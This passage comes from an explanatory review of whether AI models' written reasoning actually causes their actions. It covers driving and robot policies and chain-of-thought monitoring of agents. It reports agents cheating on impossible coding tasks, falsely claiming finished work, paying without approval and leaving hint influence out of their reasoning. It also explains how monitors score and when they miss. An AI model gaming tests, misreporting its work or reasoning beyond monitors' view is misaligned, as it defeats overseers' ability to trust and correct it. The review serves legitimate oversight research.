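A language model that only rephrases its source can at best reproduce the feature scores, multipliers or logged conditions accurately. One that can also run the controller may detect that a reason suggested by SHAP, or by the model's own general knowledge, is false before anyone reads it.

In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) have a language model query a driving simulator over several rounds. The model can add or remove a vehicle, force one to take a different action, or look up what one was doing. If a car slowed down near a junction, for example, the model can remove the truck ahead and rerun the simulation. If the car no longer slows down, that is evidence that the truck was a cause. Forcing the car to keep its speed would show what happens next but wouldn't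 explain why it slowed down.

In 10 driving scenarios, the method improved the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five language models tested. For four of them, it also improved a reader's accuracy in predicting the car's goal by 23%. Another language model served as both reader and judge. Perceived correctness measures plausibility, so the improvement in goal prediction is better evidence that the simulations added information about the cars.

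In both this system and FAX, the language model writes its answer after the last test, so it can still overstate a result or add an untested reason. Storing each test with the claim it supports would let a reader check for these errors. For the claim "slowed down because of the truck", the record would contain the original scene, the scene without the truck, and the car's action in each.

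## Driving and robot policies that write their reasoning before acting

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and text into movements, write their reasoning before they act. A driving model might write that it will move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane, and then plan a path. The text can influence the path because it comes first, but the model may be able to plan the same path without it.

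### From camera image to movement

A typical driving VLA works in four steps:

1. An image encoder converts the camera images into lists of numbers that a language model can process.
2. The language model receives these lists together with text, such as a route instruction and the car's recent speeds and positions.
3. It writes its reasoning, one word fragment at a time.
4. An action stage produces a path, usually a series of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds.

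Foutter and colleagues write the last two steps as a product of probabilities. With *o* for everything the model observes, *z* for its reasoning and *a* for its action:

P(*a*, *z* | *o*) = P(*z* | *o*) × P(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The second factor contains *o* as well as *z*, so the model still has the images, the instruction and the car's recent motion when it chooses its path. Any of these can affect the path without passing through the text.

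How easily the reasoning text can affect the path depends on the action stage, which varies among the designs Manalu and colleagues describe. AutoVLA keeps generating after its reasoning, but from a codebook of physical movements instead of words. Two versions of Alpamayo write one sentence, then pass the language model's internal state to a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path. That internal state contains information from both the images and the sentence. ORION's planner receives a single list of numbers from the language model, not the words. OmniDrive's planner does not receive the reasoning, so the researchers left that model out of their experiments.

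Robot arms often use a more structured format called embodied chain of thought (ECoT). *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a version in which the model restates the task, makes a plan, picks the current subtask, describes the next movement and lists visible objects before it outputs an action. Much of this text repeats. In 1,110 recorded episodes, an average of only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next.

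Writing all the text took about five seconds per action on a simulated arm. Duan and colleagues cut this to about two seconds by letting the model choose each action using the text from the previous step while it writes the new text in parallel. A faster version updates the text in the background and takes about 0.7 seconds per action. Both versions completed more tasks than the original, but a log that pairs each action with the text written at the same moment would mislead an auditor, because that text did not affect the action. The log needs to store the exact text that the action stage received.

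To test whether the text affected the action, Duan and colleagues also made the model act after only some of its reasoning and measured how far this action was from its usual one. When the model acted with no reasoning, the difference was notably small. They suggest this is because they built on OpenVLA, a model trained to act without reasoning. After the new training, the model could evidently still go directly from image to action.

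### Planning from speed and history

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, looked for such routes in driving models by fine-tuning them with different inputs removed from the training data. Their full training set contained about 50,000 situations built from recordings of real driving. They scored each model's plans for the next three seconds. The open-loop score compares a plan with what the human driver did. For the closed-loop score, a simulated car follows the plan while other traffic repeats its recorded movements.

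| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images and no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasoning, but no past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Reasoning, but no past positions or present vehicle state | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Reasoning, but no past positions, vehicle state or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

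The model with no images did about as well as the full model, colliding in 2.45% of cases compared with 2.15%. Removing the car's state and history hurt performance far more than removing the reasoning.

These results partly reflect how easy the test is. Most cars keep moving much as before over three seconds, so speed and recent positions predict much of the path. Manalu and colleagues object to the training experiments because a model trained without reasoning is a different model and may have learned to do without something that the full model uses.

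Song and colleagues also edited the finished model's text, which avoids the objection. They replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another situation, then let the model write its plan. Its scores were 92.39 and 92.17, almost the same as before. Replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene also had almost no effect. The model had learned to describe the camera images in its reasoning but to base its driving on something else.

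The researchers mirrored the car's past positions, so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right, but kept the images and present state the same. Two models consistently reversed their planned direction, which showed that their plans depended on the car's past positions. For one of these models, the researchers also read the accompanying text and found that it contradicted the path in every case they tested. For example, the log could contain sound reasons for a left turn when the car turned right.

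In another test they added a small sideways speed to the car's reported state. When this was 10% of the car's speed, the end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the extra speed would carry the car. At 2%, it moved just as far as the extra speed would carry the car. Any planner that relies on the reported state should shift its path by that much, so only the excess shift at higher values suggests a problem.

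Attention weights are much weaker evidence than the swapped decision because attention does not measure causal effect. In the final layer, 27% of the path's attention went to the car's state, history and route, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. Song and colleagues conclude that planning relies almost entirely on the state, history and route. But 19% is a substantial share, and in the early and middle layers the reasoning received more attention than those inputs did.

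The training data may explain part of the result. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasoning after being given the path the human driver went on to take, so the models learned from explanations of a known answer. They did not need to work out the path in writing, because they could predict it from other inputs. Further training with reinforcement learning rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the right format. It did not help, probably because a model could earn all of these rewards without using its written reasoning.

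### Five contradictory reasons at a green light

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, also replaced the text of trained models, but only in one scene, where a car accelerates straight through a green light. They tried five replacements: two observations (a pedestrian is approaching the crossing, the light has turned red) and three actions (accelerate, turn left, turn right). If the text guided the car, the five paths should have diverged.

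Two driving models were tested, and each model's paths stayed close together when camera images were available. OpenREAD's paths began to separate when the researchers masked the images, and separated further when they also masked the car's history. The text could therefore influence OpenREAD's path, but only when better information was missing. The text did not affect Alpamayo-1.5's path in any condition.

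Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "functionally decorative" for these models' actions. One scene can't support such a general claim, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the experiment as an existence proof. The result for Alpamayo-1.5 is also ambiguous. Its path did not change with the text even when the text was the only informative input left, which could mean either that the action stage does not use the text or that the replacement text never reached it. Manalu and colleagues later found that edits to the text did change this model's paths in a set of 349 driving events, so the text does not always lack influence on its actions.

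A car that keeps going in this test can also be defended, because its cameras show a green light and braking hard in response to a false sentence would be dangerous. As with the language models that ignored a corrupted program trace, the behaviour can be sensible and still show that the text does not control the outcome.

The rest of *CausalDriveBench* compares how well models answer 7,285 causal questions about driving scenes with how well they plan a path. One such question is whether the car would have behaved differently without a certain pedestrian. Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to path error, with a correlation of about −0.1. The model with the most accurate answers (70.6%) ranked fifth on path error, and the model with the lowest path error ranked seventh on the questions. A comparison of 13 models could easily miss a modest relationship, and it does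 not show whether any one model's text affects its path.

### Agreement and dependence

Manalu and colleagues ran the most careful of these driving experiments. They edited the reasoning of four finished models in five ways and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, as described earlier. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the path's average shift in metres for three of the edits.

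| Model and test set | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text in the usual place, but its content makes little difference. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence hardly moved the path, while all three edits that changed the decision moved it by about half a metre or more. With Alpamayo-R1, rewriting the decision had a clear effect, but negating it or replacing it with a decision from another scene had very little. If the meaning of the sentence controlled the path, all three edits should have moved it.

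Even the largest of these effects was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This doesn't necessarily mean the text has little influence, because a car that can't see may plan a path to almost anywhere, while a car told to pass a truck on the other side needs to move only a metre or two. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.09 metres on average, which would be more than half the width of a typical lane if the shift were across the road, but only a slight change of speed if it were along the road. The averages combine both directions, so they show that the path depends on the text, but not that it moved as the text said.

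The researchers also checked whether the path ended on the side named in the unaltered text. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. AutoVLA's text was thus the most accurate description of the path even though it hardly affected it, while the text of the model most affected by its own reasoning was right only about half the time.

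AutoVLA's text and path could agree because they share a cause. The model also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left would be enough to produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left. A passenger could still use the sentence to predict what the car was about to do. But a safety driver could not count on changing the car's course by correcting the sentence, and an investigator could not assume that the sentence explains the turn.

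The two Alpamayo models have the same design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 was trained further with reinforcement learning. Chembu and colleagues report that Alpamayo's rewards included one for agreement between its reasoning and its path. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to the meaning of its text than the other model, but it did not match its stated direction any more often. Two models are too few to show that the training caused either result.

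### "Nudge left" on a curved road

Alpamayo's poor score for direction may be partly due to how direction was measured. Manalu and colleagues use the sideways position of a path's last point to decide which side the path reaches, and they describe no correction for the shape of the road. This method works for a turn at a junction but works badly for "nudge left", which means moving a little to the left within the lane.

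Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second for five seconds on a road that bends gently to the right, with a radius of 250 metres. For a gentle bend, the sideways shift is roughly the distance squared divided by twice the radius:

sideways shift = 50² ÷ (2 × 250) = 5 metres to the right

If the car nudges half a metre to the left as stated, it still ends 4.5 metres to the right of where it was originally heading, so the measure counts the statement as false. It would have counted "nudge right" as true even if the car had not nudged at all. With equal numbers of left and right bends, a perfectly accurate model could score about 50%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 46%, which is close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance.

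The median positions are more informative. Bends should affect the "left" and "right" groups about equally, so a real half-metre nudge in each direction should leave a gap of about a metre between the groups. The gap was 0.01 metres for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.27 metres for Alpamayo-R1. These small gaps support the view that the stated side means little, but a car that moves around a parked truck may return to the middle of the lane before the path ends, which would also remove the gap. AutoVLA's groups were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that its statements were mostly about turns or other large movements. The measure therefore suited AutoVLA much better than the Alpamayo models.

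A fairer test would measure the car's distance from the centre of the lane as it passes the obstacle. Another would give a model the same scene twice, once with "nudge left" and once with "nudge right", and subtract one path from the other. The bend is the same in both runs, so it cancels out. Some of Manalu and colleagues' edits already reverse a nudge this way, but the distances they report do not show which way the path moved.

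To test whether the text responds to the scene, they also erased the object it named, using 425 objects across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, so the models were not reciting stock phrases, but the planned paths did not always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but planned nearly the same path. The researchers found these mismatches by inspection and do not say how common they were.

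### A robot arm that follows its text

Text had a much larger effect in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that writes new reasoning before each set of ten actions. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tabletop tasks such as turning on a stove. All ten tasks share the same scene, so the camera image does not show which one the robot should do.

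The researchers replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials under each condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
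| Object names replaced | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows make a good causal test because they share the same starting scenes and wrong instruction, and differ only in the reasoning. This comparison gives the 47.8-point recovery mentioned earlier, and success improved on all ten tasks. With the instruction wrong, only the reasoning named the right goal, so the robot must have used it.

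Corrupting the reasoning also lowered success, by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct. The researchers watched five of these trials, all on one task, and in the two that failed, the robot went for the object named in the corrupted text.

However, the reasoning text did not fully determine the actions. With correct reasoning and a wrong instruction, success was still 38.0 points below normal. Before running the test, Trinh and colleagues predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. The instruction evidently also affects the action without going through the reasoning, although part of the shortfall may come from giving the model contradictory texts.

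The correct text may have looked more powerful than it usually is because most of the replacement names referred to objects that were not in the scene. A robot told to turn on something that isn't there has little basis for following that text over another that names a visible stove. The result might differ if both texts described tasks the robot could do. The 47.8 points also combine the effects of two changes, since the experiment removed misleading reasoning and supplied correct reasoning. A trial with a wrong instruction and no reasoning would separate these effects.

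Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that also suggests people can correct a robot by editing its written reasoning. Researchers rewrote a robot's reasoning once per attempt using human feedback, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. The instruction was correct throughout, so the new text helped with the robot's own mistakes.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a less favourable result for the same DeepThinkVLA model. Its tests edited one kind of statement at a time, such as whether the robot was holding an object, where things were or what it should do next. These edits did not move the action in the intended direction, although the model's training was meant to make its actions depend on its reasoning. The two results are compatible because the tests changed only the reasoning, so the model could still rely on the image and the instruction. An edit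 can also disturb an action without steering it, which would not be enough for someone trying to correct the robot.

### When the action needs the text

The results probably differ because text matters most when it contains information the action stage needs and can't easily get elsewhere. In Trinh and colleagues' main test, the correct reasoning was the only source of the right goal. In the driving tests, the images and the car's recent motion were still available and usually enough. OpenREAD fits this pattern because its text began to affect the path only when the images were gone.

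Trinh and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning in three other sets of tasks, where the scene offers more clues about the task. Success fell by 3.2 to 6.2 points, compared with 19.3 for LIBERO-Goal in the same series of tests. The correct instruction was available in all four sets, so having the right information elsewhere does not fully protect a robot from wrong reasoning text.

The type of action matters too. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested driving models at the Chinese car maker Li Auto on choosing a navigation command, such as a direction to take, and on planning a path to a target. They gave the models reasoning that did not match the scene.

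| Reasoning supplied | Score for commands (F1, out of 100) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14 | 1.83 m |
| The model's own, with direction words reversed at random | 16.80 | 1.88 m |
| A fixed text from a different situation | 11.84 | 2.00 m |

The wrong text ruined the commands but hardly affected the paths. A command is little more than the conclusion of the reasoning, so the model can copy it from the text. A path also requires distances and the positions of obstacles, which the text does not give precisely. A log from such a model would be a much better account of why the car chose to go left than of why it passed half a metre from a parked van.

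This is harder to apply to ordinary driving, because a model writes its reasoning from the same images and instructions that its action stage receives, so the text cannot contain new information about the scene. Trinh and colleagues could add information only because they took the reasoning from a run with a different instruction. In normal use, the text can add only conclusions that the model worked out while writing. The action will depend on the text if the action stage can't easily reach those conclusions by itself. Researchers make a similar argument about language models that cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps.

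Lin and colleagues' other results fit this account. Writing the reasoning first raised the command score of their least-trained model from 63.73 to 68.89. It lowered the scores of their two better-trained models by more than a point, presumably because those models could already choose well from the images. Better-written reasoning removed this disadvantage, so the quality of the text also matters.

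A model trained to choose first and explain afterwards had a command score of 74.50, compared with 72.14 for reasoning first and 73.49 for no reasoning. On a set of robot-arm tasks, success was 69.2% when the explanation came last, 67.1% when it came first and 62.0% without one. The model can apparently learn from examples of reasoning without having to write any before it acts.

This small improvement gives engineers a reason to put the explanation last. The order matters a great deal to an auditor, because an explanation written after the choice cannot have caused it. Such an explanation may still describe the causes correctly, but it needs the same checks as one from a separate language model. The log should therefore record whether the explanation or the choice came first.

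### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues tried to make driving models more faithful during training. They first compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning that rewarded good driving. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

They therefore trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge explanations. The driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a choice of manoeuvre, such as keeping its lane or yielding, and then plans a path. Pinocchio makes five checks:

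1. The description fits the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path also fits the justification.

The fifth check catches cases where the manoeuvre is described too vaguely to test properly. For example, a path might count as "yielding" without giving way to the cyclist mentioned in the justification.

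For each check, Pinocchio estimates the probability that the two parts are consistent. The driving model's reward gives equal weight to these estimates, the accuracy of its path and its use of the required format:

reward = −(path error) + sum of log(probability of consistency) over the five checks + format reward

Because of the logarithm, a single serious contradiction adds a large penalty. Five probabilities of 0.9 add about 0.5 in total, while one probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

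Pinocchio was trained on judgments by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 examples, Gemini's judgments matched the majority of four human judges about 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio's accuracy on new examples was 87%, with equal weight given to the consistent and inconsistent groups.

The researchers tested the trained driving model on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training it on scenes from the United States.

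| Training reward | All five checks passed | Description fits image | Path fits justification | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path accuracy only | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

The reported gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between 61.4% and the other two totals. The gain over training for path accuracy alone is large, and average path error rose by only about 15 centimetres. The gain over the stronger alternative is modest, and although Pinocchio's training made the path fit the text more often, the text described the scene less accurately. An investigator who needs to know what the car had detected might prefer the other model.

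Gemini graded the driving model's output in both training and this test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini accepts. Scores from a new panel of human judges would be more independent.

Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their model's reasoning and path were both appropriate to the hazard, and the path matched the reasoning, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is a difference of about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. All the models missed the great majority of the hazards.

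A higher score on the five checks does not show that the reasoning caused the path, because text and action can agree without one causing the other, as in the earlier red-light example. During training, a driving model can earn the reward by letting its text guide the path, or by planning the path directly from the image and learning to write text that fits. Pinocchio cannot distinguish these cases because it receives the image, the finished text and the path, but no information about how the model computed the path. This is a concern in practice because AutoVLA's stated directions matched its path more than nine times in ten, although changing the text made little difference.

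The hazard test has the same limitation, because an added cyclist can affect the text and the path separately. The researchers also trained a version whose reward involved swapping pieces of reasoning, which comes closer to rewarding the path's dependence on the text. This version passed all five checks in only 43.9% of cases, but that score does not establish whether its path depended more on its text.

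Testing whether Pinocchio's training made the written reasoning affect the car's actions would require editing the trained model's text. In a scene with a clear road, a tester could replace "keep speed" with "slow down for the cyclist", leave the image unchanged, and measure whether the car brakes more than it does when "keep speed" is only paraphrased.

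## Chains of thought in general-purpose AI agents

A language model that uses tools can be an optimizing controller in the same sense as a driving policy. It observes text, such as a user's request, the contents of a file or an error message. Its actions are tool calls that run a command, edit a file or make a payment. RL trains it to choose calls that lead to high reward.

An auditor can list less in advance for a general-purpose AI agent than for the Brussels heating policy. An agent may read a hundred files and write tens of thousands of words before it acts, so its written reasoning is often the most convenient record of why it did something.

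### A reward for the outcome

Suppose an agent has to repair a program and earns a reward of 1 if the program then passes its tests. In one attempt, its reasoning identifies the fault correctly. In another, the reasoning blames the wrong function, but the edit happens to fix the program anyway. With *z* for the reasoning and *a* for the action, training maximizes

average reward = average of *r*(result of *a*)

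The reasoning *z* does not appear in the reward, so both attempts earn 1, and training makes both texts more likely. A true text has an advantage only if it leads to better actions more often than a false one.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other institutes, compares an agent's chain of thought to a network's activations. If the chain of thought earns no reward for how it looks, training shapes both only through their contribution to the final result. The researchers see an opportunity in this. Developers reward final answers for looking helpful and harmless, so an agent may learn to leave things out of them, such as a plan to cheat, that still appear in its chain of thought.

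The separation is incomplete. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also change the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that people who read the reasoning may rate the answer differently, and developers may then train on those ratings.

### Corrupted steps and hints

Researchers began testing the reasoning of language models well before most models learned to reason through RL. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning text and checked whether the answer changed. Turpin and colleagues instead added features to the question that biased the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong et al., 2026) summarizes their finding that these features drove the predictions while the written explanations gave other reasons.

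Later studies often use a hint as the biasing feature. For example, the researcher adds to a multiple-choice question that a Stanford professor has indicated the answer is D. If the model switches to D and does not mention the professor, its reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, show why counting such omissions is harder than it looks. Suppose a model that gets no hint guesses among four options, so it picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise:

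share choosing D with the hint = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

effect of the hint = 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60

The hint produced 94% of the D answers (0.80 ÷ 0.85). But a researcher who sees only the two rates can prove this for just 71% of them (0.60 ÷ 0.85), because some of the answers would have been D without the hint. The lucky guess is a backup cause, like the timer in the heater example, and nobody can tell which individual answers it would have produced.

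Guan and colleagues therefore have a second model, the monitor, read the output and judge whether the hint influenced the answer. The monitor gets a perfect detection score if it flags at least the provable share. In this example, it could do so after catching only three quarters of the answers that the hint produced, so a perfect score does not mean that the reasoning disclosed the hint every time. Guan and colleagues recommend questions where the model would rarely give the hinted answer without the hint, since the provable share is then almost the same as the share the hint produced.

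Hints are also unusually easy for a model to use without mentioning them, because copying "D" requires no written reasoning. Guan and colleagues call their own hint questions simple and unrealistic, and add more natural ones. In one, a patient includes a self-diagnosis among the symptoms. In another, the user tells an anecdote either as their own or as somebody else's and asks who was in the wrong.

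### When the model has to write

Korbak and colleagues argue that harder tasks are different because of how the Transformer, the usual design for language models, works. A Transformer passes each word fragment through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and from earlier words to later ones, but not from a late layer back to an early one. To use a late layer's result in the early layers, the model has to output text, which then enters at the bottom of the stack.

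Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has 100 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. A problem that requires 350 steps in strict order takes at least four passes through the layers, so the model has to carry intermediate results through its text at least three times.

The joint paper calls the resulting claim the "externalized reasoning property". It has two parts: a Transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and people can by default understand what it writes. The architecture supports the first part, while the second depends on models having learned from human text to use words roughly as people do. A model could in principle give words private meanings, and Korbak and colleagues warn that much more RL on outcomes could weaken this tendency. A model designed to reason at length in its activations would not need to write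 its reasoning at all.

On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning because it tends to, even though it doesn't need to. The paper distinguishes this propensity from necessity and notes that nobody knows how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far.

Necessity is also a weaker condition than mediation. It guarantees that some of the reasoning the model uses is in the text, but the rest may stay in the activations, and the prompt can still affect the action directly. Whether a control task requires written reasoning depends heavily on how difficult the decision is. Setting a damper from two sensor readings probably requires none, while planning a month of maintenance around prices, staff and deliveries might require some.

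### Answers that survive a contradiction

Other researchers think the text is mostly a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. In Khanzadeh (2026), *Project Ariadne*, an agent based on GPT-4o first answers a question with written reasoning. Another model then rewrites the first step so that it contradicts the original, and the agent continues from there to a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1:

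faithfulness score = 1 − similarity

A case counts as a violation if the contradiction was strong but the answers were still nearly the same.

| Type of question | Average faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the new first step was a denial that people have caused climate change, but the agent's final answer was almost identical to the original (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is "theater" and that the model's stored knowledge determines the answer.

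The experiment does not fully support this, because the agent wrote all the later steps itself. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it. If the final answer depended on that correction, the text affected the answer, but the case still counts as a violation. An experiment could distinguish text the agent ignored from text it repaired by fixing the later steps so that they all follow from the false premise.

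The figures are also rough. The paper describes 500 queries in its set-up but 30 audited traces in its discussion. The overall violation rate of 76.7% matches 23 of 30 traces, but the rates in the table cannot come from only 30, because 96% requires at least 23 traces and 92% requires at least 12 others, for a total of 35. Although the paper is about agents, it describes no tool use, so its results concern answers to questions.

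The difference between mathematics and the other subjects is large enough to take seriously, and Korbak and colleagues would expect it. GPT-4o can recall a fact about the climate without intermediate steps, but it often needs intermediate results to complete a calculation.

Ye and colleagues measure confidence instead of the final answer, which can reveal smaller effects. They corrupt one step, delete all the steps after it, and compare the model's margin, meaning how far it favours the correct answer over the best wrong one:

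loss of confidence = (margin with the original steps − margin with the corrupted step) ÷ |margin with the original steps| × 100

A score of 100 means the model no longer favours the correct answer when its reasoning is corrupted, and 0 means the corruption made no difference. On school arithmetic problems, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 to 8 billion parameters both scored above 96. On logic puzzles, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek 20.6. A Gemma model got 99% of the puzzles right but scored −52.5, meaning it became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning was corrupted.

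Gemma's score of −52.5 means that the original reasoning lowered its confidence. Ye and colleagues describe this reasoning as a rationalization with no functional role, but a text with no role would score about 0. The deleted steps complicate the result further, because Gemma may have gained confidence from having less text to read rather than from the error.

In the same study, the effect of a corrupted step peaked about 70 to 85% of the way through the reasoning. Later steps contributed little or even reduced confidence. An investigator who skips to the last lines of a long log may therefore be reading the part that had the least effect.

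*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to list the features active in five open models when they answered directly and when they answered after reasoning. Removing the shared features from the direct run lowered the probability of its answer, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect.

However, the amount of overlap poorly predicted the causal effect of the shared features. When the overlap was above the median, the causal effect was above the median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some features that strongly affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning, which is good evidence that a text can leave out a cause. The result provides little evidence about difficult tasks, because the study included only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without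 reasoning, and so did not need the text.

### Leaving out a cause and still predicting conduct

Suppose an agent hires repair firms for a landlord and always picks the firm at the top of the search results. An auditor can confirm this by reordering the list. In its reasoning, the agent never mentions the order and always cites the firm's good reviews, so the reasoning is never a faithful account of why it chose that firm.

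The landlord may care more about whether the agent pays deposits without approval. It does so in 20 of 100 jobs, and in 18 of those its reasoning includes a remark like "the owner is away, so I will pay now and explain later". Similar remarks appear in 4 of the 80 jobs where the agent does ask. A monitor that flags these remarks catches 90% of the unapproved payments and wrongly flags 5% of the other jobs, so the reasoning is very useful for this question even though it is worthless for the earlier one.

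Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, and they argue that most practical purposes do not require faithfulness. They also note that a faithful explanation may not help a monitor, for example if the explanation is in French and the monitor cannot read French. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers any available evidence about what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

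The basic score in *Monitoring Monitorability* is

monitorability = share of target cases flagged × share of other cases not flagged

The landlord's monitor scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A monitor that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. More common measures depend on how often the behaviour occurs. One of these, the F1 score, combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a monitor is right about 99% of bad cases and 99% of good ones. If half the cases are bad, its F1 score is 0.99. If only 1% are bad, half of its alarms are false and F1 falls to 0.66. The monitorability score is 0.98 both times, so researchers can use it to compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

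To know whether a monitor is right, they need cases with a known answer, and they use three kinds:

| Test | Example | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The same question with and without a hint | Signs that the hint influenced the answer |
| Process | A physics problem that experts can solve in only three ways | Use of one of the three solutions |
| Outcome | A coding task that no honest program can pass | Signs that the agent cheated |

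The process test comes closest to checking faithfulness without examining the model's internals. If a model reaches a correct answer that is hard to guess, it almost certainly used one of the known solutions, so a chain of thought that shows none of them has left out the main part of the work.

A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the tool calls and final answers. A monitor that read all three usually did best. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and Guan and colleagues describe most models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In one impossible coding task, an agent considered replacing the program's clock and wrote that doing so was "arguably cheating". The tool calls would show the replacement but not the agent's view of it.

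The monitor missed few cases in the outcome tests, except in one set. In that set, the researchers removed an image or made every tool fail, and counted the agent as misbehaving if it claimed to have finished the task or hid that it could not. The agent can make such a false claim in one sentence, without planning. The researchers found that some texts in this set contained no sign of the deception for the monitor to detect. They cite earlier work by Emmons and colleagues to support the point that monitoring is less reliable when a task does not require reasoning.

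These results cover models such as GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, which are no longer the most capable. The comparison left out models whose suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so others can run the tests on newer models.

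### Models that need less text

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but by November its researchers expected it to become harder to interpret and monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines two abilities that could make the reasoning text less informative: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains.

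Pachocki and colleagues found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more without writing out their reasoning, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

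This seems to conflict with *Monitoring Monitorability*, which found that RL did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale it tested, but the two studies measured different things. *Monitoring Monitorability* measured how much a monitor could learn from the text that models actually wrote, while the later study measured what models are able to do. A model that no longer needs to write down its reasoning may still do so.

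The UK AI Security Institute published figures on the first of these abilities in December 2026. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how long the problems would take a student, not how long the models took.

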